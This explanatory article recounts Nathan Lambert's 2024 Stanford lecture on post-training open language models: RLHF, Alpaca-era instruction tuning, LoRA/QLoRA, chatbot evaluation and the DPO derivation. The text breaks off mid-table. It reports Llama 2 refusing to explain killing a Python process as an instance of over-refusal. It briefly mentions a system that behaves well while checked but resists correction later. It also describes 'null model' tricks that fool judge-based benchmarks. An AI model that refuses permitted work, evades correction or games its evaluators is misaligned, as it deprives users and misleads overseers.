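# Nathan Lambert's 2024 Stanford lecture "Aligning Open Language Models"

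## The lecture and what it meant by alignment

*Aligning Open Language Models* is a guest lecture that Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gave at Stanford University on 18 April 2024. It is about turning freely downloadable language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI had shown with ChatGPT in November 2022 how useful such an assistant could be, but it did not release the model for download. Lambert described how people outside the large companies spent the next year and a half learning to build something like it.

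Stanford (2024) listed the talk in the spring programme of CS25, a weekly seminar on the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. The course carried one pass/fail credit, required only attendance and let anyone watch the livestream. Lambert spoke over Zoom. Meta, whose Llama models underlie much of the history he covered, released Llama 3 the same day. Lambert gave the release a single slide because he thought it had more to do with the scale of open models than with alignment.

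Lambert had taken part in much of what he described. In *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he recalls arriving at Berkeley in August 2017 to study microscopic machines and realising that he ought to be working on AI. The well-known professors he approached turned him down as a student, and a postdoctoral researcher eventually took him on. He finished a doctorate on machine learning and robotics in 2022 and that May joined Hugging Face, whose website hosts many downloadable models. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a widely read explainer on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI had used to train it, and Hugging Face had him form a team around the subject. He moved to Ai2 in October 2023. He also had a stake in the subject. He told the Stanford audience that for much of 2023 he had not known whether there would be any RLHF work for a specialist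 in open research.

Lambert said he wanted to retell what had happened since ChatGPT, a period he called a blur, so that listeners could tell "what still matters and what does not". The talk is roughly chronological. It starts with a few minutes of early history, then covers ChatGPT, the rush to copy it, and the instruction-tuned models of spring 2023, starting with Alpaca. It then turns to the middle of 2023, when models seemed to improve slowly while people argued about refusals and built new ways of scoring chatbots. Lambert next uses some mathematics to introduce direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way of learning from human judgements that had its first successes that autumn. He closes with the wider field of 2024 and current directions, chiefly the shortage of human-written data and the need for better evaluation. He warned that he was leaving out many models and a lot of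 older academic work on which the rest depended.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model on huge quantities of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, training makes the token that actually came next more likely and the others less likely. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text.

Lambert illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook he began soon after the lecture. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act of Congress on internet gambling and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made from the same base model, answered in two sentences that Bush was president and gave the dates of his terms. All the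 training that produces this change is called post-training.

RLHF, in the form that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, takes three steps.

1. *Instruction fine-tuning.* The developers continue the same next-token training, but only on prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to treat what it receives as a request.
2. *Training a reward model.* People look at two answers to one prompt and pick the better. From many such choices, called preference data, the developers train a second model that gives any answer a single score.
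3. *Reinforcement learning.* The assistant writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Lambert (2024) explains the choice of comparisons over marks out of ten in *Life after DPO*, a second Stanford lecture five weeks later that reused many of the same slides. He says that training on direct scores did not work, while training on pairs did, and pairs were easy to collect. Judging is also easier than writing, since most people can say which of two poems they like better without being able to write either.

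In the last step of RLHF, developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so too much of this training produces answers that score well but that nobody likes. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce one particular answer, token by token, whereas RLHF grades whole answers and also trains the model to avoid bad ones.

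### RLHF before ChatGPT

Lambert spent about five minutes on the history of language models before ChatGPT. He started with Claude Shannon's statistical model of English in 1948 and jumped to the transformer in 2017, followed by GPT-1, ELMo and BERT in 2018. GPT-2 provided evidence in 2019 that models improve predictably with more computing power. It also prompted an argument about release, because OpenAI at first held it back as too risky. In 2020, GPT-3 surprised people by picking up tasks from a few examples in the prompt. The 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether such models do more than follow patterns in their data, but discussion moved on when ChatGPT came out a year later.

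This history of language modelling includes RLHF only from ChatGPT onward. The second chapter of Lambert's book covers the earlier history of RLHF. *A Tiny History of RLHF*, the edition of that chapter published by Manning, divides the story into three eras: origins to 2018, 2019 to 2022, and 2023 to the present. In *Lecture 1*, the opening slides of a course based on the book, Lambert lists the papers from each era.

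Up to 2018, nobody was applying the method to chatbots. In 2008, Knox and Stone had people score a program's individual actions. In the central paper, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare stretches of behaviour, for instance in Atari games, and trained a program on a reward learned from those comparisons. The paper showed that human comparisons could replace a hand-written reward for tasks such as a simulated backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula.

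Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it a year later to train models that summarise text. The InstructGPT paper, published by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, defines this middle era. It showed that the three steps above could train a model to follow instructions in general, whereas earlier projects had mostly focused on one task at a time, and it became the template for ChatGPT. Anthropic published its own work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant in the same year, along with preference data that open researchers were still relying on in 2024.

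The obvious choice for the period since 2023 is the DPO paper by Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, published in May 2023. They showed that a developer can train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's course slides, DPO dominated open models by 2024.

The scramble that Lambert described in 2023 looks a little different in light of this longer record, because the recipe had already been published when ChatGPT appeared. Open developers lacked the means to follow it, especially human preference data, and Lambert was still listing that shortage in May 2024.

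### "Necessary, but not sufficient"

Lambert asked near the start of the lecture whether ChatGPT could exist without RLHF, and answered that RLHF "seems to be necessary, but not sufficient".

The "not sufficient" half is easy to accept. Pretraining, the making of the base model, is still most of the work, as Lambert said, and according to the book RLHF succeeds only from a strong starting point. ChatGPT was also a product that included more than a model. From its first day, a separate filter checked what the model wrote. Lambert remembered many meetings in early 2023 at which people urged him to build an "open ChatGPT". In hindsight the goal made little sense to him, because releasing a model's weights does not release the system around it.

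As evidence that RLHF was "necessary", he noted that OpenAI had credited it as an important tool when announcing ChatGPT, and that Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 also relied on it. Such widespread use suggests that RLHF was necessary but doesn't prove it, because companies copy one another and may adopt a method that worked for the leader even if others would have worked too.

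Lambert said he always returned to a figure from Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper. It rates versions of Anthropic's models on an Elo scale, which chess uses to rank players from the results of individual games. In Lambert's reading, it shows RLHF producing more desirable behaviour "in really dramatic ways", though he cautioned that nobody could place another company's model on the same scale. The figure is good evidence that this training greatly improved Anthropic's models by the company's own measure, but it cannot rule out other methods achieving the same result. *RLHF 201*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Lambert from a few months earlier, explains that Constitutional AI has a model judge answers against written principles. Results from that line of work are therefore evidence for learning from preferences generally, but less clearly for using human feedback.

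Lambert's other piece of evidence is a remark in the Llama 2 paper that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers like those at Meta, yet proved "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". This struck Lambert because reinforcement learning, his own field, had never been cheap or quick. He attributed the difference to Meta adjusting a trained model rather than teaching one from scratch. The remark carries some weight because it comes from people with no prior attachment to the method, but it concerns the method's efficiency, which doesn't make the method indispensable. Lambert had also told Latent Space that outsiders do not know what costs and timescales Meta had in mind, given the size of its team and budget. In his book, he calls RLHF far more expensive than simple instruction fine-tuning.

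Preference training would be unnecessary if an equally good assistant could be made without it, and researchers did try to make one. Lambert writes that many papers after ChatGPT claimed to approximate RLHF with a limited amount of instruction fine-tuning, but that as the literature matured, researchers kept finding RLHF and related methods hard to do without. According to the course slides, which are less emphatic, much of the field in 2024 saw RLHF as one tool among others, possibly an optional one. The evidence in the lecture itself supports only the more modest claim that the leading assistants of the time all used preference training and that it made them a good deal better.

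### Two meanings of alignment

Lambert defined alignment broadly as training a model to mirror a user's desires, with any loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce). This includes both instruction fine-tuning and RLHF. He defined RLHF more narrowly, as a specific tool for training models on human data. He also promoted a newer term, preference fine-tuning, to cover both RLHF and methods like DPO that use the same data without reinforcement learning. The broad definition of alignment is common in teaching. For example, CSCI 5541 NLP, a university course on language processing, uses almost the same words.

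Researchers who worry about the safety of advanced AI usually mean something else by alignment. Lecture slides from Princeton include an informal definition from the AI researcher Sam Bowman, who asks how to bring the implicit goals of AI systems into line with the goals and values of their users. The slides also include a "starter-pack" version for language processing, which covers only how to get a pretrained model to perform language tasks reliably. Lambert's definition is much closer to the starter pack, because it concerns how a model responds to requests. Bowman's question is about what the system is, in effect, aiming at. It also raises a concern about control, because a system with the wrong aims might give excellent answers while people are checking and still resist correction later. Under Lambert's definition, such a system would count as aligned for as long as its answers stayed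 good.

Speaking to Latent Space about the written constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, Lambert said that training on it teaches the model to prioritise its contents but does not mean the model believes them. He thought the link between preference data and any particular written value was unknown.

When a member of the Stanford audience asked what future alignment had if simple methods could undo it, Lambert replied that safety was not the only thing that mattered, since the same training makes people like a model more and improves its code and mathematics. In reply to another question, he said that to protect something really important, developers need layers that limit what the model can do, because someone will always find a new way to prompt it. This is close to safety researchers' concern with control, though he did not describe it as part of alignment. Asked whether aligned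 models reason about a user's intent, he said that the chat model itself does not, and pointed to the separate classifiers that companies run alongside it. However, a chat model can learn to refuse requests without a separate classifier, and one had recently refused too many.

### The Llama 2 refusals

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, people asked its chat version how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model refused, and the example became famous. Lambert called the backlash a defining moment of the period because it forced developers to say what they thought a model should and should not do.

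He illustrated the dispute with an example from XSTest, a set of test prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023 to catch what they call exaggerated safety. It contains harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that a model should refuse. It needs both because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Lambert drew on XSTest for RewardBench, his test of reward models, and found that some reward models handled safety well, some favoured refusing everything and some favoured answering everything.

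Lambert's work contains two explanations of the Llama 2 episode, which point to different remedies. In the lecture he treated it as a disagreement about values, over whether a chat model should be safe or do as it is told. In the later course he lists the refusal of nearly the same question, about a Linux process, as a symptom of over-optimization, along with long-windedness and flattery. On that account, training has pushed the model too far towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including caution. This seems the better explanation of the Python case, since it is hard to think of anyone who wanted that refusal. But it does not help with requests on which reasonable people differ. A more accurate reward model would still have to reflect somebody's judgement about those requests, and "a user's desires" is no guide when the user wants one thing and the developer, or a third party,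 wants another.

Some developers responded by releasing models that refuse less, usually labelled "uncensored". Lambert found the label confusing, since no one had explicitly censored the models, and preferred "direct" or "unbiased". In the lecture he traced the trend to the Llama 2 backlash, but according to his slides from May 2024, one of the first models with that label dates to April 2023, three months before Llama 2 came out. The backlash probably increased existing demand. Lambert said that he had no clear solution to how much a model should refuse, and that the answer would differ between organisations and between individuals.

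## The first open chat models, from Alpaca to Guanaco

Open developers got a strong base model in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers could request it for non-commercial use. They still needed examples of good answers to train it on, and few could pay people to write them. A group at Stanford had one of OpenAI's models write the examples instead, and in March it released Alpaca, the model trained on them. Lambert described Alpaca as the first model to change the general view of what open developers could do.

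### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Alpaca's developers did only the first of RLHF's three steps, instruction fine-tuning. They took their method of producing training data from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). That paper appeared a few weeks after ChatGPT, although Lambert dated it to before.

1. People write 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and a language model continues the list with new ones.
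3. The same model writes an answer to each new instruction, along with any input the task needs, such as a sentence to correct. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit. Otherwise it tends to produce inputs of one kind, for instance only grammatical sentences for a task about spotting errors.
4. A filter drops instructions that overlap too much with existing ones, mention images or look malformed. The rest join the pool, and the cycle repeats.
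5. The developers fine-tune a model on the result.

Wang and colleagues collected 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were correct in every part. Fine-tuning on this data still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar language tasks. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. Untuned GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like.

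In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the training data and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on it. Lambert described the method in the lecture as asking a stronger model for more prompts, but it was *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) that added the stronger model. It kept the 175 seed tasks, simplified the procedure and used text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model, to write 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, and cost less than $100.

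Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, since the judges had built Alpaca and the prompts were mostly everyday requests such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues warned that the test was limited and reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They soon closed the public demo because of its cost and inadequate content filters.

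The price attracted as much attention as the quality. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a LessWrong discussion titled *Alpaca*, thought people had not realised how big a deal it was to train a model so cheaply on another company's outputs. OpenAI's terms forbade using those outputs to develop competing models. Meta's licence restricted what developers could do with LLaMA, so for a while they published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, and users had to obtain the original weights and run a script to combine the two.

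The seed tasks were still in use in 2025, when *REFINE-AF* described an attempt to generate instructions from the same 175 tasks with small open-weight models. The first phase took about 20 days on one A100 to produce 15,000 instructions.

### Real conversations: Vicuna and Koala

*Vicuna* (2023) came out less than three weeks after Alpaca. LMSYS, a group of students and academics centred on Berkeley, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The prompts came from real users, and many conversations had several turns. LMSYS trained the model only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300.

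Lambert thought ShareGPT's data was much better than Self-Instruct's because its prompts were much more varied. He also called it a legal grey area. Most of the datasets had no licence, and the people who shared their conversations had not agreed to have them used in training. LMSYS said it had no plan to release its data, but ShareGPT conversations circulated on Hugging Face anyway. Ai2 later built WildChat, a similar collection, by offering a free chatbot to people who first agreed to have their conversations released.

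Vicuna also introduced a cheap way of scoring chatbots. LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions and then mark the answers out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, which became the headline claim of "90% ChatGPT quality". LMSYS labelled the claim "fun and non-scientific". A ratio of total marks makes models look close together. In another comparison in the same test, even untuned LLaMA got 74% of Vicuna's marks. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

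Koala, also from Berkeley, combined ShareGPT and Alpaca data with older public collections. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) also included Anthropic's 160,000 human comparisons, but without reinforcement learning. They marked each answer as "helpful" or "unhelpful" during training and used the "helpful" marker in testing. About 100 paid crowd workers judged the results, though Lambert remembered the judges as graduate students. The workers rated Koala equal to or better than Alpaca 70% of the time on real user queries.

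Lambert credited Koala with adding diversity to the data, but the Koala experiment gives little support for the idea that this diversity helped. A version trained only on ChatGPT's answers did slightly better than the one trained on all the data. Geng and colleagues had expected the full mixture to do better, and they cautioned that the difference might be noise.

### Answers written by people: Dolly and OpenAssistant

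Lambert said everyone remembered Dolly, from the software company Databricks, for its human-written data, but only the second version was trained on such data. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, an older 6-billion-parameter model trained for 30 minutes on one machine with Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In *24th March 2023*, Willison (2023) regretted the use of Alpaca's data because of its legal restrictions. Dolly 2.0 followed three weeks later. Willison wrote in *Free Dolly* that Databricks recruited 5,000 employees to help write 15,000 requests and answers, which it released under an open licence.

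Dolly 2.0 was not very good. According to its model card on Azure AI's *dolly-v2-12b* page, it is "not a state-of-the-art model". Lambert attributed this mainly to its base model, Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI had trained for scaling experiments. Dolly was important because companies could legally use it for commercial purposes.

OpenAssistant was far larger and relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people. Lambert's slide listed over 1,000 people. Each conversation is stored as a tree that starts with one volunteer's prompt. Several others wrote competing replies, and each reply could branch again. Volunteers also ranked the replies to the same message, so the collection provides both example answers for instruction fine-tuning and preference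 data for a reward model.

The total of 66,497 conversation trees somewhat overstates how much conversation the OpenAssistant dataset contains, because 52,159 of them consisted of an opening prompt alone and only 10,968 were complete. A small number of very active contributors wrote a large share of the text. Lambert still called the dataset probably the first major success of the period, and he ended his lecture by asking for more projects like it.

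CarperAI used this data almost at once for the full three-step RLHF recipe, and Stability AI released the resulting model, StableVicuna, at the end of April 2023. The developers first fine-tuned Vicuna further, then trained a reward model on three preference datasets, including OpenAssistant's and Anthropic's. Finally, they applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. Lambert thought CarperAI had been well ahead of its time. Few others followed that summer, and he suspected that Stability's priorities had shifted.

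### Training on a single processor: LoRA and QLoRA

All these projects needed powerful hardware, because fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. In the notation of *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), a layer that used to compute $W_0x$ from its input $x$ now computes

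$$W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen matrix of original weights, $A$ and $B$ are the new trainable matrices, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. The rank $r$ sets how narrow the new matrices are. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. With $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The largest saving is in training memory. In ordinary 16-bit training, each parameter takes two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and eight for the optimizer, which keeps two running averages in 32-bit form. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this comes to 84 GB, slightly more than one A100 holds. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced memory further by compressing the frozen weights to four bits each. The last two columns below use its measurements for LLaMA 7B.

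| Memory for a 7B model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 14 GB | 14 GB | 5 GB |
| Added weights | none | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Gradients | 14 GB | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Optimizer | 56 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Total | 84 GB | about 14 GB | about 5 GB |

Intermediate results of the calculation take additional memory, and *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) puts the practical figure for QLoRA at about 12 GB. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B takes 780 GB at 12 bytes per parameter. QLoRA reduces that to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU.

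Four bits can represent only 16 values. Since trained weights tend to follow a bell curve, Dettmers and colleagues spaced the 16 values so that each would represent about the same number of weights. Each block of 64 weights shares a scaling constant, and a second round of compression shrinks those constants. During training, the program expands each layer's weights back to 16 bits when it needs them and passes the gradients through to the small added matrices. If GPU memory runs short, it temporarily moves optimizer data to the computer's main memory.

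Dettmers and colleagues made Guanaco by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on about 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant, keeping the top-ranked reply at each turn. Training took 24 hours on a single GPU. With GPT-4 as judge, Guanaco's score on Vicuna's 80 questions was 99.3% of ChatGPT's.

Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that this number meant little and concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were "not trustworthy". The number had a margin of error of 4.4 points, and GPT-4 gave higher marks to whichever answer came first. Human raters put the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion parameters, third of eight models, while GPT-4 put it last. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 65B Guanaco scored 62.2, slightly below the 63.4 of untuned LLaMA. Training on FLAN v2, a collection of conventional language tasks, produced the best MMLU score at that size but the worst chatbot.

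### Did LoRA hold open models back?

Lambert praised Guanaco as a clear step up, but he was sceptical of LoRA. At Hugging Face his team had set up RLHF for 7-billion-parameter models on modest hardware. The training curves looked right, but after weeks nobody had used the code to make a really good model. By April 2024, he said, the consensus was that LoRA had "some sort of weird limitation" that made very good models much harder to make. He advised anyone with enough processors not to use it. Asked about combining LoRA with DPO, he said he hadn't seen that work well either, but that this might be a blind spot of his.

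The QLoRA paper already contained a possible explanation. Developers usually added LoRA matrices only to the attention mechanism in each layer, and Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning that way. They matched it when they added the matrices throughout every layer. But most of their comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. In the one result at 11 billion, full fine-tuning scored 62.0 and QLoRA 60.9. They compared QLoRA only with ordinary LoRA on the larger LLaMA models, so full fine-tuning could still have had an advantage at that scale.

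A better test came in September 2025, when John Schulman, the lead inventor of PPO, and others published *LoRA Without Regret* on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog. They found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it is set up properly. According to chrisg777's summary, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, this means adapting the layers outside attention as well and using a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times higher than in full fine-tuning. LoRA still does worse with large batches and when the training data contains more than it has the capacity to learn. It uses about two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results.

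Thinking Machines had a commercial reason to publish this, since it launched a paid LoRA training service within days (Kellogg 2025, *ThinkyMachines*). Still, the findings are specific enough for others to check, and they agree with the 2023 result about adapting every layer.

These results also suggest that Lambert's trouble with LoRA came more from his settings than from a limit of the method. Reinforcement learning, which his team was attempting, suits LoRA especially well. A reward carries very little information compared with a full written answer, so the added matrices need to store less. In Schulman's tests on mathematics, even a rank of one was enough. Lambert was probably right about what people were achieving in early 2024, and right that something odd happens to the gradients with large batches, but his advice to avoid LoRA when possible has held up less well.

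### Style without substance?

Geng and colleagues noticed that Koala stated falsehoods very confidently, and wondered whether small models learn to copy a large model's style before they learn its accuracy. Gudibande, a member of the Koala team, investigated this with others in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", published in May 2023, the same week as QLoRA. The paper became the strongest objection to the approach.

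Gudibande and colleagues trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT, varying the size of the base model from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and the amount of ChatGPT text from 0.3 to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and ability, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well, and training on more ChatGPT text sometimes made factual accuracy worse. They concluded that open developers should concentrate on better base models.

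Imitating GPT models was not the whole problem. Guanaco's training data came from volunteers, and OpenAssistant's rules forbade them to use GPT models, yet Guanaco also had a near-perfect chatbot score and showed no gain in knowledge. A few thousand conversations teach a model how to answer, whether people or models wrote them, but they probably can't teach it much about the world.

The paper's objection was also narrower than its title suggests. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation worked for a specific skill when the training examples targeted it, and they allowed that much more data or a better base model could close the gap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used both, and imitation clearly transferred ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned much stronger small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked reasoning from its large model R1, and the 7-billion-parameter version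 solved more than half the problems on a hard high-school mathematics competition.

In his book, as in the lecture, Lambert gives the base model most of the credit. But he rejects the idea that later training only changes style, and says the whole field had to learn in 2023 that this idea was wrong.

### Four ways of keeping score

Open developers could not pay people to compare each new version of a model, as companies such as Anthropic could. Lambert wanted an evaluation that would give an engineer an answer in 10 to 15 minutes. Four evaluation tools appeared within a few months of each other in 2023.

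| Tool | What it measures | Speed | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Votes by visitors who compare two anonymous models | Weeks at first, later days | Voters' taste in style; unequal access for developers |
| AlpacaEval | How often a judge model prefers an answer to that of a fixed rival | Minutes | Favours long answers |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4's marks out of ten for answers to 80 two-turn prompts | Minutes | Few prompts; little room at the top |
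| Open LLM Leaderboard | Accuracy on standard tests, mostly multiple choice | Automatic, with a queue | Says little about conversation; test questions leak into training data |

LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena and created MT-Bench. Lambert considered the Arena the most authoritative of the four, but of little use for daily work, since small developers often couldn't get their models in and needed to know how good a model was before releasing it. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench were fast enough for daily work. AlpacaEval took its prompts from the test sets of projects such as Vicuna, Koala and OpenAssistant, which probably gave an advantage to models trained on similar data. MT-Bench scores could shift when OpenAI updated GPT-4, and GPT-4 itself scored only about 9.

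Lambert's team at Hugging Face built the Open LLM Leaderboard to see how its models compared with others. It became a popular way to discover new models. But in his view it solved none of the fundamental problems, and for a long time its scores showed no improvement from RLHF.

Lambert's general complaint was that "we don't know what an increase in score means". Developers of base models know that a model has improved when it gains two points on an average of ten tests, but nobody could say what it meant for a model to beat GPT-4 on 30% of AlpacaEval's prompts.

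There was some evidence that the judges were reliable. LMSYS's follow-up study of MT-Bench found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. AlpacaEval's developers later corrected for length, which brought its rankings closer to the Arena's. But in 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that such scores could be manipulated with a "null model" that gave the same answer to every question, with text designed to confuse the judge. It won 86.5% of its comparisons on the corrected AlpacaEval and scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, higher than Lambert's figure for GPT-4. Even when no one intends to cheat, ordinary training can produce models that exploit milder versions of the same weakness.

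Human votes also had problems. "The Leaderboard Illusion", published in April 2025 by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the highest rating about two standard errors above the true one. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around 20% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

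In the lecture, Lambert worried mostly about the automatic judges and treated the Arena as a slow but reliable reference. He is more cautious in his book, where he warns that gains on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the Arena do not always carry over to harder abilities. Hugging Face replaced the tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones in 2024 and retired the leaderboard in March 2025.

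## Zephyr, Tülu 2 and the shift to direct preference optimization

In the summer of 2023, most open chat models had no training beyond instruction fine-tuning, since few teams besides CarperAI had got full RLHF to work. Direct preference optimization (DPO) offered a way to learn from preference data with a single loss function. Lambert skipped most of the algebra in the lecture because it "quickly becomes a rabbit hole", but it is fairly short and explains both why the method spread and how it can go wrong.

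### The RLHF objective and the Bradley-Terry model

DPO has the same goal as RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer. The first term is the average reward $r(x,y)$ over the model's answers. The second is the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.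 The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

People supply choices between answers, not rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is

$$p(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

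where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. They then need reinforcement learning because an answer is a string of separate tokens, so they cannot differentiate the objective directly.

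### Deriving DPO

1. *Find the best model for a given reward.* Reversing the sign of the objective and dividing by $\beta$ turns it into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

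This is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one. There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum in practice.

2. *Write the reward in terms of that model.* Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

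3. *Substitute this into Bradley-Terry.* Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

4. *Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$,* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

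The ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model now serves as the reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Training needs only these probabilities for the two existing answers in each pair, so the model generates no text during training. The loss takes about four lines of code.

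### What the loss leaves open

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows one preference pair initially and in two possible later states. A log-ratio is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for one answer, so +2 means the answer has become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as it was at the start of training.

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
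| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer rises | +2 | −1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both answers fall | −1 | −4 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.554 |

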